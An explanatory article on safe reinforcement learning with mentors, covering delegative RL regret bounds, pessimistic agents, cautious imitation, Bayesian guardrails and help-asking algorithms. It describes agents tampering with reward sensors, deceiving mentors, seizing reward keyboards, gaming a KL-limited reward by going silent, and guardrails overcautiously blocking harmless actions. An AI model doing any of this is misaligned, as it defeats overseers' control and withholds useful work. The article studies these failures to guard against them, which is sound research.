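The horizon grows with the fourth power of every factor in front, so a constant of 3 instead of 1 would make it 81 times longer. Twenty hypotheses instead of ten would make it 83 times longer.

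Much of this comes from requiring a guarantee for each hypothesis separately. If a designer considers the ten hypotheses equally likely and only wants the average regret to be below 0.1, the same formula gives 322 million steps, which is 10,000 times fewer.

The bound on queries is far more encouraging, and we can calculate it exactly because this part of the proof states its constants. With a horizon of 3.2 trillion steps, Kosoy's formulas set η to about 0.001 and T to about 1,000. The agent starts with 3.3 bits of uncertainty, and each query reduces this by at least 0.000055 bits in expectation. Averaged over the hypotheses, it therefore makes at most about 61,000 queries before it either stops querying for good or discards the true hypothesis. The chance that it ever discards the true hypothesis is at most 0.9% on average, and at most 9% under any single hypothesis.

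All these figures are upper limits, not forecasts. In the furnace example, the agent needed at most eighteen queries to settle the matter, and the proof allows for bad luck at almost every step. Kosoy's paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how much better than these limits the algorithm does in practice.

### What the designer must fix in advance

The paper acknowledges that its analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and that its algorithm is not "anytime", meaning that the algorithm's parameters depend on the discount factor. If a designer sets η and T for a horizon of a million steps and then runs the agent with a horizon of a billion, the theorem still bounds the regret, but the bound can't fall below C × ηN, however far ahead the agent looks. The formulas for η and T also contain ε and d, so the designer must know roughly how good the mentor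 is and how much reward the agent can lose through a recoverable mistake.

The dependence on N is the more serious obstacle. The bound grows with the number of hypotheses even when they share structure, as they usually do in real problems. The gridworld experiment with Mentee had 15¹⁰⁰ possible mentor policies, and with that many hypotheses Ξ would be more than 10¹⁷⁶. Kosoy expects that bounds in terms of the number of states and actions are possible, but leaves them to future work.

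The theorem also assumes a strong form of realizability, in which one of the N pairs describes both the true environment and the mentor's true policy. If the technician in the furnace example has a habit that neither hypothesis allows for, the theorem does not apply.

Kosoy (2017) first proved the guarantee in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum. The proof gives the a^(1/4) bound without working out the factor Ξ. The post also covers infinitely many hypotheses, provided they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The regret then still tends to zero as γ approaches 1, but the theorem gives no rate. Kosoy believed the results would extend to a much larger class of environments than finite Markov decision processes, but not to arbitrary ones.

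One proof assumes that every state is reachable from the starting state. This assumption is much weaker than ergodicity, which also requires that the agent can return to the starting state from every other state. It therefore allows traps that the agent can enter and never leave. It also doesn't narrow the problem, since unreachable states can be left out without changing it. A commenter under the post argued from this assumption that the result seemed to hold only in ergodic environments.

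### When only the mentor knows the reward

Kosoy's first design of this kind was delegative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent doesn't see the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants from how they behave. The agent learns from the mentor's actions both what is dangerous and what is worth pursuing.

The mentor then has to meet a stricter standard. A merely sane mentor may spend most of its time on pointless actions, and an agent that can't see the reward couldn't tell these from useful ones. Kosoy therefore required the best action to be the mentor's most likely one. Any other action had to be exponentially less likely the more value it lost, and the mentor had to become more careful as the horizon grew.

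For the least reliable mentor the theorem allows, with a horizon of a million steps, the exponent is 10,000 times the share of value that the action loses. An action that destroys half the value must be at most e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the best action, while one that wastes a single step's reward can be 99% as likely. The mentor can therefore make small mistakes often, but must almost never take an action that leads into a trap.

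In return, the guarantee covers general environments, not only Markov decision processes, and the regret over n steps is on the order of n^(2/3), compared with n^(3/4) for the agent with a sane mentor. Kosoy also considered a mentor who is unsure how the world works. If the agent's prior treats the mentor's beliefs as well calibrated, the agent eventually does as well as anyone could expect given those beliefs. It may still fall into a trap that the mentor considered unlikely.

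### When the reward signal can go wrong

The reward an agent observes may be wrong. In 2017, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied agents whose sensors or software can report more reward than the agents have earned. Such an agent may come to prefer a state in which a faulty sensor always shows the maximum reward. They found that traditional methods do badly on this problem, even under strong simplifying assumptions.

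Kosoy's 2017 post handles the problem by dividing the states into uncorrupt and corrupt ones. In a corrupt state, neither the reward signal nor the mentor's advice is reliable, for example because the agent has covered its own camera or deceived the mentor. A mentor is "locally sane" if it is sane in the uncorrupt states and never takes an action there that could lead to a corrupt one. There must also always be a nearly optimal action that keeps the agent out of the corrupt states. Hypotheses may differ about which states are corrupt, but where they classify the same state as uncorrupt, they must give it the same reward.

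Under these conditions, the agent's regret is again proportional to a^(1/4). The proof replaces all corrupt states with a single state that gives a reward of 0 forever. This makes corruption an ordinary trap, so the earlier theorem applies. Because the agent can avoid corruption while losing almost no reward, the best value in this altered world is nearly the same as in the real one. A later post, *More precise regret bound for DRL* (February 2018), includes corrupt states in a bound with the full factor Ξ.

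The 2019 paper leaves out corruption for lack of space, according to *New paper* (2019), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported Kosoy's work. MIRI wrote that, under certain assumptions, the agent will "never" have its reward or advice channel tampered with. That slightly overstates the theorem, because there is a small probability, which the designer can choose, that the agent discards the true hypothesis. MIRI also noted that the protection from traps extends to harmful changes the agent could make to its own program. Such changes are irreversible actions that a sane mentor would not take.

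### Catastrophes the mentor cannot prevent

A sane mentor already avoids every catastrophe, so the theory is unsuitable for the use that Kosoy cares about most, in which an AI averts a disaster that people can't avert alone. Suppose a dam has a small chance of bursting each day until someone repairs it. Each day of delay lowers the expected long-run value, so a sane mentor would have to carry out the best repair plan without wasting a day.

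*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (November 2017) relaxes this requirement. It divides the uncorrupt states into safe ones, where someone has averted the catastrophe, and dangerous ones, where it can still strike. The mentor must be sane in safe states, but in dangerous states it may let value "leak" at a rate δ per step, roughly the rate at which the catastrophe strikes.

Let τ be the average number of steps the best policy needs to reach safety. If the catastrophe is much more frequent than once per horizon, and τ is much shorter than the horizon, the regret is at most proportional to

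δ × τ^(1/4) × a^(−3/4)

With a horizon of a trillion steps, τ = 16, and a catastrophe that strikes once in twenty billion steps on average, this comes to 0.1, ignoring the unstated constant. Such a catastrophe would strike about fifty times over the horizon, so doing nothing would be hopeless.

The post's example resembles a combination lock. Someone has to enter the right string of n binary digits and then confirm it, and every step until then carries a small chance of catastrophe. Confirming a wrong string also causes a catastrophe. The mentor doesn't know the code and enters or deletes digits at random, but it can recognise whether a complete string is right. It nearly always starts to delete a wrong string, and it confirms the right one with probability at least ε.

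With n = 40 digits there are about a trillion strings, and the example makes the chance of catastrophe per step proportional to 1/n⁵, or about one in 100 million. A mentor working alone is almost certain to fail. The agent can enter a string proposed by one of its hypotheses and query the mentor once the string is complete. By the theorem, the agent's probability of catastrophe falls as n^(−1/4) as the code gets longer, because the example also lengthens the horizon and makes the catastrophe rarer.

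The bound declines slowly. If the constant is 1, it is 0.4 for 40 digits and reaches 0.1 only at 10,000. The agent also has an advantage over the mentor, because its N hypotheses amount to a short list of candidate codes that includes the right one. The example shows how an agent with useful prior knowledge can draw on a mentor who recognises a good plan but could not have found it, though not where such knowledge would come from. The post compares the set-up with an "approval-directed" agent, an idea of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, treating each string as a plan that the mentor may or may not approve.

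### The programme behind the theorems

Kosoy's theorems are part of a research programme that seeks AI systems whose learning has proven guarantees. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* calls the approach "desiderata-first". Researchers first specify a precise criterion that is enough to make an algorithm safe, then look for algorithms that provably meet it, rather than starting with a promising algorithm and trying to make it safe. A regret bound that holds in worlds with traps is one such criterion. MIRI's announcement says that Kosoy's models make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions, but that Kosoy thinks they capture some of the most essential features of the problem.

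Later versions of the design rely on the mentor in other ways. A commenter on *My take* points out that Kosoy's example of one variant, timeline-driven delegative reinforcement learning, still requires people to behave well, for instance by giving well-calibrated estimates of their chances of success.

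## Pessimistic agents and the bound on unprecedented events

Mentee never explores by itself, but it will press a switch that nobody has ever touched if it expects enough reward. Kosoy's agent first checks whether any surviving hypothesis forbids the action, which is feasible because it considers only a short list of finite worlds. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that shows similar caution in nearly any world. It plans for the worst of the world-models it finds plausible, and it asks a mentor when it has no acceptable plan or when the mentor might do much better.

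The agent is meant for designers who can't list in advance everything that might go wrong. Cohen and Hutter point out that even where states recur, allowing only the actions the mentor has taken in the same state isn't enough, because an action may stop being safe as the world changes.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Like Mentee, the agent starts with one prior over world-models and another over mentor-models, and it updates the second only when it queries. The designer also sets the pessimism level β, a number between 0 and 1. On each step, the agent ranks its world-models by posterior probability and collects them from the top until they cover more than a share β of the posterior. It then looks for the policy π with the best worst case, which means the one that maximises

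the minimum, over all ν in the set, of V(π, ν | h)

The agent takes that policy's next action and repeats the calculation at the following step, with a new posterior and possibly a different set.

Suppose a robot has four world-models, with posteriors of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03. All four predict that its usual routine is worth 0.4. Three predict that pressing an unmarked switch is worth 0.9, but the one with posterior 0.07 predicts that pressing it is worth 0. The expected value of pressing is 0.93 × 0.9, or about 0.84, so Mentee would press. A 95% pessimistic agent (β = 0.95) considers the top three models, because it needs all three for the posteriors to sum to more than 0.95. The lowest value they predict for pressing is 0, so the agent keeps to its routine. At β = 0.8 the top two models are enough, and the agent presses the switch. It would also press at β = 0.95 if only the model with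 posterior 0.03 predicted 0.

The agent has to leave out some world-models because a large class contains, for every action, a model in which that action ends all reward. An agent that considered every model would therefore find a worst case of 0 for every action. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003), who found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Other researchers plan for the worst case within a margin of error around the known dynamics. But knowing the dynamics of every state that well requires having already observed all the failures the method should prevent.

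The design reverses an earlier one by Sunehag and Hutter, whose optimistic agent explores because it plans for the most favorable model in a set. Pessimism discourages an agent from trying new things, so the pessimistic agent needs a mentor who tries them.

### When the agent asks

Unlike Mentee, which queries when it expects to learn something, the pessimistic agent queries when the mentor might earn more reward than the agent can safely count on earning by itself. On each step, the agent does the following.

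1. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model from its posteriors and calculates X, the value of that mentor's policy in that world.
2. It calculates Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy.
3. It draws a random number Z, which is always positive but can be arbitrarily small. Z might, for example, be spread evenly between 0 and 2.
4. It queries if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0.

If X is 0.7 and Y is 0.4, the agent queries the mentor when Z is below 0.3, which happens with probability 15%. With this choice of Z, the query probability stays below one half unless Y is 0.

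The agent draws models from the posterior, as in Thompson sampling, but never acts on the model it draws. An overly optimistic draw therefore makes it more likely to ask the mentor, whereas the same draw could lead an ordinary Thompson sampler to take a disastrous action. Because Z can be tiny, the agent eventually responds to any lasting advantage the mentor has. Z must also sometimes exceed 1, so that the agent regularly acts by itself and learns the results of its own policy.

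When Y is 0, every plan leads to zero reward forever in at least one model of the set, and the agent always queries. Cohen and Hutter assume that the real rewards never fall below some small positive number, such as 0.01, but that the agent doesn't know this and still considers a reward of 0 possible. Under this assumption, they prove that Y is 0 on only finitely many steps, with probability 1.

### Matching the mentor

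Cohen and Hutter prove the same two performance results as for Mentee. In the limit, the agent's value at least matches the mentor's, and the query probability tends to 0. They assume realizability for the environment and the mentor but don't need priors with finite entropy.

The proof uses a lemma that all models in the set eventually make nearly the same predictions as the true environment about the results of the actions the agent actually takes. The worst-case value of the agent's own policy therefore converges to its real value.

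Suppose the mentor's policy remained better by some fixed margin infinitely often. The agent would then keep querying, sometimes for k steps in a row, and the predictions of the models in the set would converge for the first k steps of the mentor's policy. If the mentor's advantage lay within those k steps, copying the mentor for k steps would have a better worst case than the agent's own plan, and the agent would have chosen to copy. So the advantage must lie more than k steps ahead, for every k. That is impossible, because discounting makes rewards far enough ahead worth less than the margin. With γ = 0.9, for example, rewards more than 34 steps ahead add up to less than 0.03 of value.

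Once the agent matches every mentor it still considers possible, X can no longer exceed Y by much, and the positive noise Z suppresses the remaining queries.

Neither result includes a rate. Cohen and Hutter say nobody has found finite performance bounds for agents in such general environments, except for how well an agent predicts the results of its own policy. They argue only informally that the agent will outperform a human mentor. A 99% pessimistic agent should act on any pattern of which it is more than 99% sure, and they suspect that people very often miss patterns that their observations make that certain.

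### The theorem on unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter define an event E as any set of histories that end in an action. E might contain every history in which the latest action opens a valve on a full tank, or in which it will probably cause a fire the next day. The event is unprecedented until such an action first occurs. Their safety theorem states that

P(the agent itself never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

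Here w is the prior probability of the true environment μ. The product c × w is the prior probability of a second world-model, μ_E, which is identical to μ until E happens and gives a reward of 0 on every step from then on. If μ_E has a thousandth of the prior probability of μ, then c = 0.001.

Unlike the performance results, the bound holds from the first step and covers the agent's infinite lifetime. The mentor may still cause E, but if the mentor can be trusted not to, E will probably never happen.

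For c to be above zero, the agent's class of world-models must contain μ_E. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. A program for μ_E runs μ and checks on every step whether E has happened. Designers therefore have to know roughly how much computation it takes to recognise the event, but they don't have to describe it or even think of it.

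### Why the agent respects precedent

The proof has two parts. The first shows that the agent won't cause E as long as μ_E is in its set.

1. Until E happens, μ and μ_E predict exactly the same observations and rewards. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same numbers, so the posterior of μ_E stays at c times the posterior of μ.
2. If the posterior of μ_E is above 1 − β, the set must contain μ_E. The set covers more than a share β, so the models outside it have less than 1 − β between them.
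3. In μ_E, any policy whose next action causes E is worth 0, so its worst case is also 0.
4. Either some other policy has a worst case above 0, and the agent follows that, or none does, and the agent queries the mentor.

The agent can therefore cause E only if the posterior of μ_E has fallen to 1 − β or below, which requires the posterior of μ to have fallen to (1 − β)/c or below. The second part of the proof bounds the probability that the posterior of μ, the true environment, ever falls that low.

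Suppose that the true model gives a lamp an 80% chance of lighting up, that its only rival gives it 50%, and that both have a posterior of one half. The inverse of the true model's posterior is then 2. If the lamp lights up, the posterior rises to 0.615 and the inverse falls to 1.625. If it stays dark, the posterior falls to 0.286 and the inverse rises to 3.5. Since the lamp lights up 80% of the time, the average inverse after one observation is 0.8 × 1.625 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 2, the same as before.

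This always holds, so the inverse is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. Doob's inequality states that a martingale that is never negative has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Cohen and Hutter compare the martingale to a share price. If the inequality failed, one could make an expected profit by buying a share and selling it once it reached k times its purchase price, but nobody can profit on average when the price is a martingale.

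So the probability that the posterior of μ ever falls to a hundredth of its prior is at most 1%. In general, the probability that it ever falls to (1 − β)/c is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), the ratio of that value to the prior w, which is the bound in the theorem. The same bound covers all events with an equal or larger c at once, because the guarantee can fail only if the posterior of μ falls too far.

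The model μ_E has the same form as the hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. That hell needs nearly all of the prior weight to control a Bayes-optimal agent, but a weight above 1 − β is enough to control a pessimistic one. A rich model class already contains a hell for every event. Since real rewards never fall to 0, all these hells are false, and the agent is safe only as long as it doesn't learn this. The mentor can refute each one by causing its event E. If reward continues, the posterior of μ_E drops to zero, and the agent is then free to cause E itself.

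### How close to 1 the pessimism level must be

If w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, μ_E has a prior probability of 0.00001. For the probability of safety to be at least 99%, 1 − β can be at most a hundredth of this, so β must be at least 0.9999999. At β = 0.95 the formula gives a negative number, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w by having the mentor act alone for the first N steps and then using the agent's posterior as its prior. Suppose that on ten of those steps the rival models gave what happened half the probability that the true model gave it. The odds on the true model then rise by a factor of 1,024, from 1:99 to about 10:1, which makes w about 0.91. The required β falls to about 0.999991.

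The mentor's experience can't raise c, because μ and μ_E keep the same ratio until E happens. Even if w were nearly 1, β would have to be at least 0.99999. And w may stay well below 1 however long the mentor acts, because the mentor's experience gives no evidence against models that differ from the true one only about things the mentor never does.

Designers don't know c either, since it depends on the true environment and on an event they may not have thought of. With a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program, c halves for each bit needed to describe E, so a c of 0.001 corresponds to about ten bits. An event that takes 100 bits to describe, about the length of a dozen typed characters, has a c of roughly 10⁻³⁰. With w = 0.01, the agent would then need a β with 34 nines after the decimal point. Designers can instead choose β and infer that the guarantee covers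 all events up to a certain description length.

### What follows for the mentor's habits

Let E be the event that the agent takes an action the mentor would never take in that situation. The mentor can't cause E by definition, and the agent probably won't be the first to cause it, so the probability that E never happens approaches 1 as β approaches 1. This corollary requires that a program in the class can work out which actions the mentor would never take. An action the mentor would take even once in a billion times doesn't count.

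Another corollary is that, while μ_E is in the set, the agent calculates that causing E can't help it towards its goal, because no plan gains any worst-case value from what happens after E.

Cohen and Hutter discuss informally what pessimism means for an agent that might seize control of its own reward. Suppose an operator rewards the agent by typing a number on a keyboard. The agent's observations fit both a model in which reward is whatever someone types on that keyboard and one in which reward is how satisfied the operators are. A Bayes-optimal agent would benefit from taking over the keyboard to test which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set gives this plan the low value it has in the second model. Cohen and Hutter present this argument only as a plausible motivation.

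An agent with β close to 1 does not necessarily behave just like its mentor, and Cohen and Hutter give a counterexample. The mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads brings a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 1/2, so the mentor's policy is worth 0.75. At any β, the agent's share of heads eventually stays above one half, with probability 1.

The proof uses the performance result. Suppose the agent picks tails and, counting from that step, never picks heads more than half the time. Its best option would be to alternate, starting with tails, which is worth 0.737 for γ = 0.9. This is below 0.75, so such steps must eventually stop occurring. For γ = 0.9, the proof gives a long-run share of heads of at least 51%.

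Suppose an observer starts undecided between a fair coin and one slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor made all the choices, the observer would become 99% sure of the bias with probability at most about 1%, by the same martingale argument. With the pessimistic agent and a small enough bias, the observer becomes 99% sure of it with probability 1.

This doesn't contradict the theorem on unprecedented events. When one more heads would convince the observer for the first time, a sufficiently pessimistic agent picks tails. But its policy is then worth a little less than the mentor's, so it keeps querying the mentor occasionally until the mentor's coin comes up heads at such a moment. That sets the precedent, and the agent may then pick heads freely.

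### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee no longer applies to an event once it has happened. If patients have died in the mentor's care, "a patient dies" has a precedent, and the agent may cause another death. "A patient dies because of a wrong infusion rate" may still be unprecedented, but it takes longer to describe, so its c is smaller.

Almost every action is the first of its kind under some description, such as the first time someone opens valve 7 on a rainy Thursday. The agent is reluctant to do simple new things, whether or not they are harmful. At β = 0.95, fewer than 20 world-models can have a posterior above 0.05, so the proof can protect against fewer than 20 unprecedented events at a time. A higher β protects against more disasters but rules out more harmless innovations.

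The theorem also concerns only the action that brings the event about. In μ_E, a plan that causes E in fifty steps gives full reward until then, which with γ = 0.9 is over 99% of the total, so the agent has little reason to avoid the approach. It recalculates on every step and will refuse the fatal action, but by then every available action may be fatal. For example, a truck that is already sliding down an icy hill would hand control to the mentor, the mentor would crash, and the theorem would still hold. Reaching the point of no return is also an event, and the agent may avoid it for the same reason. However, recognising that point can take much more computation than recognising a crash, so reaching it may fall outside the class.

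Nobody can run the agent in a rich environment. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates it to any chosen precision, but the algorithm goes through every possible future up to a certain length. For γ = 0.99 and a precision of 0.01, that length is 459 steps. Even with two actions, two observations and three levels of reward, there are more than 10⁴⁹⁵ such futures. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is tractable only for very simple classes of models, and they hope it will inspire practical approximations.

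It is also unclear how much an agent with a safe β would get done. In an Alignment Forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) pointed out that such an agent might end up always deferring to the mentor. The query probability tends to 0 at any fixed β below 1, but the theorem allows this to take longer than anyone will use the agent.

A later essay, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, suggests reducing this drawback by making the agent pessimistic only about certain questions. For example, an agent given a collection of true statements and lies could be pessimistic about whether it is telling a lie, and maximise its expected reward in all other respects. This gives up part of the original advantage, because somebody now has to choose the questions.

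### Pessimism about what the mentor would do

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply the same caution to models of the mentor. Their agent imitates the mentor and uses no reward. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible mentor-model, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability. Suppose the mentor turns a valve left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1 under one model, and with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 under the other. The agent then turns it left with probability 0.6, turns it right with probability 0.1, and asks the mentor with probability 0.3.

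If an event would have been unlikely with the mentor acting the whole time, its probability under the imitator can be bounded too. This also covers rare harms that have already happened. The sum of the cubes of the query probabilities over all time is provably finite, so the query probability can exceed 10% on only finitely many steps. The total number of queries may still be infinite, as it would be if the probability fell like 1/√t.

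An imitator doesn't try to surpass its mentor. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) asks whether a reward-seeking agent can be kept close to an imitator and still improve on it. Developers of language models similarly train a model to predict text written by people, then train it further with rewards while penalising divergence from the original model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence the agent's actions would give an observer that they came from the agent and not the imitator.

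The authors show that this fails if the imitator is an ordinary Bayesian one, which averages over all its mentor-models. Their proof uses the device behind μ_E, but here it works against safety. For every mentor-model there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues maximum reward. If the switch adds 30 bits to the program, the altered model has about a billionth of the original's weight, and nothing that happens before the event can lower this ratio. An agent that waits for the event and then pursues maximum reward therefore uses up only about 30 bits of divergence in total, however long it continues, even though the real mentor might never behave like this. More training data hardly helps because, as the authors prove, simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

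They tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its total divergence from the original model could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation, where 10 nats correspond to odds of about 22,000 to 1. The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. It used most of its divergence allowance to become silent early in the conversation, and staying silent then used almost none. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the original model over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. The authors acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons other than maximising reward, so the experiment doesn't test that step of their theory.

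Their remedy is to measure the agent's divergence from the pessimistic imitator instead. With high probability, that imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does, so any limit on divergence from the imitator also holds for divergence from the mentor. If the mentor would never take an action, the imitator gives it probability 0, and any agent with a finite limit on its divergence must avoid it. If the agent finds no permitted action, it should ask for help. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently. Where catastrophes are possible, the authors are reluctant to recommend replacing it with a few separately trained models unless there is a strong argument that these cover all the relevant possibilities.

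### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses Bayesian caution to check actions that another system proposes. Its guardrail rejects an action when any sufficiently plausible theory of the world gives harm a probability above a limit C. The paper compares this to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is right, so an action is safe enough if even the member who expects the most harm considers it so. By the martingale argument, the true theory stays among the plausible ones forever with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the plausibility threshold α is below δ times the true theory's prior. The true probability of harm is then never above the highest estimate from a plausible theory.

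Unlike the 2020 agent, the guardrail needs some notion of harm and data about it. An agent might then tamper with the records of harm. If the records have been correct so far, a theory that predicts actual harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well, so both stay plausible for a small enough α. If the theory that predicts actual harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can reject even the first attempt to tamper.

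One experiment tested guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes when a reward exceeds a limit, over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything, so the machine often exploded. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over all theories. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory did badly with C = 0.1, because 25 pulls with a 10% risk each leave only a 7% chance of survival.

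Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, because simple theories may still predict harm from harmless actions, no matter how much data they fit. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a further bound, on the risk that builds up over many separately acceptable actions. A guardrail withholds an AI system's prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more, compared with staying silent. People choose a separate limit on the increase over the system's whole deployment. The theorems bound the probability that training produces a predictor whose use exceeds this overall limit even with the guardrail in place.

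## Asking for help in unfamiliar situations, without a Bayesian prior

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is impractical in a rich world because it has to weigh up an enormous class of world-models. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues introduced an agent that uses no prior and judges how unfamiliar a situation is by its distance from situations it has already asked about. García and Fernández's PI-SRL had used a similar distance rule, but without a bound. As far as Plaut and colleagues knew, their algorithm was the first to guarantee, without Bayesian inference, that an agent would avoid catastrophe with high probability.

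### The chance of avoiding every catastrophe

On each of T steps, the agent receives an input, a list of n numbers that describes the situation. It then either takes an action or queries the mentor. An action's payoff is the probability that it doesn't cause a catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened so far. A catastrophe can be any irreparable harm. The product of the payoffs is the probability of completing all T steps without a catastrophe. With payoffs of 0.99, 1 and 0.98, for example, the agent completes three steps without a catastrophe with probability of about 0.97.

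The agent's regret is the product of the mentor's payoffs minus the product of the agent's payoffs, both calculated on the inputs the agent meets. The mentor follows a fixed policy, which may be imperfect. After a query, the agent sees the mentor's action and receives the payoff from that action.

The agent never observes payoffs, so its only evidence is what the mentor does. People find out whether a disaster happened, but not how likely it was. For example, a driver who runs a red light and arrives safely doesn't learn that the risk was 5%. Since the payoffs can't influence the agent's behaviour, any guarantee about that behaviour holds for all admissible payoffs at once.

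An agent becomes as safe as its mentor only if its total extra risk goes to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. This requires the extra risk per step to fall faster than 1/T. With an extra risk of 1/√T per step, the average regret per step tends to zero, but an agent that runs for a million steps takes an extra risk of 0.001 on each one, and its chance of survival is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. With an extra risk of 1/T per step, its chance of survival is about 37% however long it runs.

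Plaut and colleagues call this subconstant regret. It means that an agent set up for a longer run takes less extra risk in total, so it has to be more careful from the first step. The agent's regret doesn't fall during a run, since risks already taken can't be undone.

### Why rare queries are not enough

Plaut and colleagues first prove that if the share of steps on which an algorithm asks for help tends to zero, its worst-case expected regret tends to 1, the maximum. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that its mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

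The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into f equal sections, and a coin toss in each decides which of two actions is safe there. The safe action has a payoff of 1 throughout the section, while the other action's payoff falls steadily from 1 at the edges to 1 − L/(2f) at the midpoint. The constant L limits how quickly the risk can rise as the input changes. Both actions are equally safe at the edges, so the coin tosses can be independent, and a query in one section reveals nothing about the others.

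Suppose the agent makes 10,000 queries in a million steps, and L = 1. With 20,000 sections, the queries reach at most half of them. In the other half, the agent has to guess and is wrong half the time on average. It therefore takes the wrong action on at least a quarter of all steps, or 250,000, with an average risk of 1/80,000 each time. These risks add up to 3.1, so the agent's chance of survival is about e⁻³·¹, or 4%. With 1,000 queries and 2,000 sections, the risks add up to 31, and the chance of survival is less than 1 in 30 trillion.

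In general, the risks add up to at least LT/32 divided by the number of queries, which grows without limit if queries become rare. (Plaut and colleagues choose the number of sections a little differently, so that their proof also covers agents that make hardly any queries.)

There must be more sections than queries, but narrow sections leave little room for the risk to rise. With one section per step, an agent that was wrong every time would still survive with probability at least about 61%.

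### Similar situations and simple mentors

The agent needs two kinds of help from its surroundings. The first is an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization: what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Let π(x) be the mentor's action for input x and μ(x, a) the payoff of action a. The assumption is that for any two inputs x and x′,

| μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L × the distance between x and x′

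Suppose an agent decides from the size of a spot on an X-ray whether to refer a patient for further tests, with a radiologist as its mentor. With L = 1, if the radiologist referred a patient whose spot was 0.0001 units smaller, referring this patient too adds a risk of at most 0.0001. The assumption would fail if the risk jumped at 3 mm, because spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would look almost the same but need different decisions. Plaut and colleagues respond to this case in their 2025 paper that the two spots would be further apart under a better description. The agent doesn't need to know that description, or L, as long as it can measure how far a new input is from earlier ones.

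The problem can't be solved without some such assumption. If any departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent can do this while rarely asking for help, even if its mentor follows a simple rule.

Local generalization isn't enough. The coin-toss example satisfies it but is still hard, because the mentor's policy is arbitrarily complicated. The second assumption is therefore that the mentor's policy belongs to a class Π that the agent knows in advance and that is simple enough to learn. There are two common measures of how simple a class is.

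- The **VC dimension** is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of two actions. Take all policies that refer patients whose spots are larger than some size c. For a single spot, some of these policies refer the patient and others don't. But for two spots of different sizes, none of them refers only the patient with the smaller spot, so the VC dimension is 1.
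- The **Littlestone dimension** is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on even the best learner by choosing each input after seeing the learner's earlier answers. For the same class it is infinite. The opponent can keep choosing a size between the largest spot known not to need a referral and the smallest known to need one, then declare the learner's guess wrong.

The VC dimension of the coin-toss example is as large as its number of sections, so it grows without limit. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues requires either a finite Littlestone dimension, in which case the inputs can be arbitrary, or a finite VC dimension and "σ-smooth" inputs. Inputs are σ-smooth if, on every step, the chance of the input falling in any region is at most 1/σ times that region's share of the whole space. This prevents an opponent from aiming at the exact point where the mentor's decision changes.

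### The algorithm

The algorithm builds on Hedge, a standard method that Freund and Schapire published in 1997. Hedge keeps a weight for every policy it considers and lowers the weight when a policy turns out to be wrong. Ordinary Hedge learns the right answer on every step, but this version learns it only from some of its queries. The designer chooses a small number ε, and the algorithm works as follows for two actions.

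1. Replace the class Π with a finite list of policies that approximates it. For a class with finite VC dimension, every policy in Π must agree with some policy on the list on at least a share 1 − ε of the input space. Give every policy on the list the same weight.
2. On each step, query the mentor with probability p = 1/√(εT). After such a query, lower the weight of every policy that predicted a different action.
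3. Otherwise, draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights, and look up the action it proposes.
4. Search the memory for the nearest input at which the mentor took that same action. If its distance is at most ε^(1/n), take the action. If not, query the mentor, and add the input and the mentor's action to the memory.

The memory in step 4 starts empty, so the agent asks on its first step. Whether an input counts as familiar depends on the proposed action. Suppose the radiologist has left a spot of size 0.3001 alone, and the smallest spot she has referred measures 0.5. If the agent then sees a spot of size 0.3, it leaves the spot alone if the chosen policy proposes that, but asks if the policy proposes a referral. The agent therefore acts by itself only when the mentor has taken the same action on a nearby input, and local generalization limits the action's extra risk to L × ε^(1/n).

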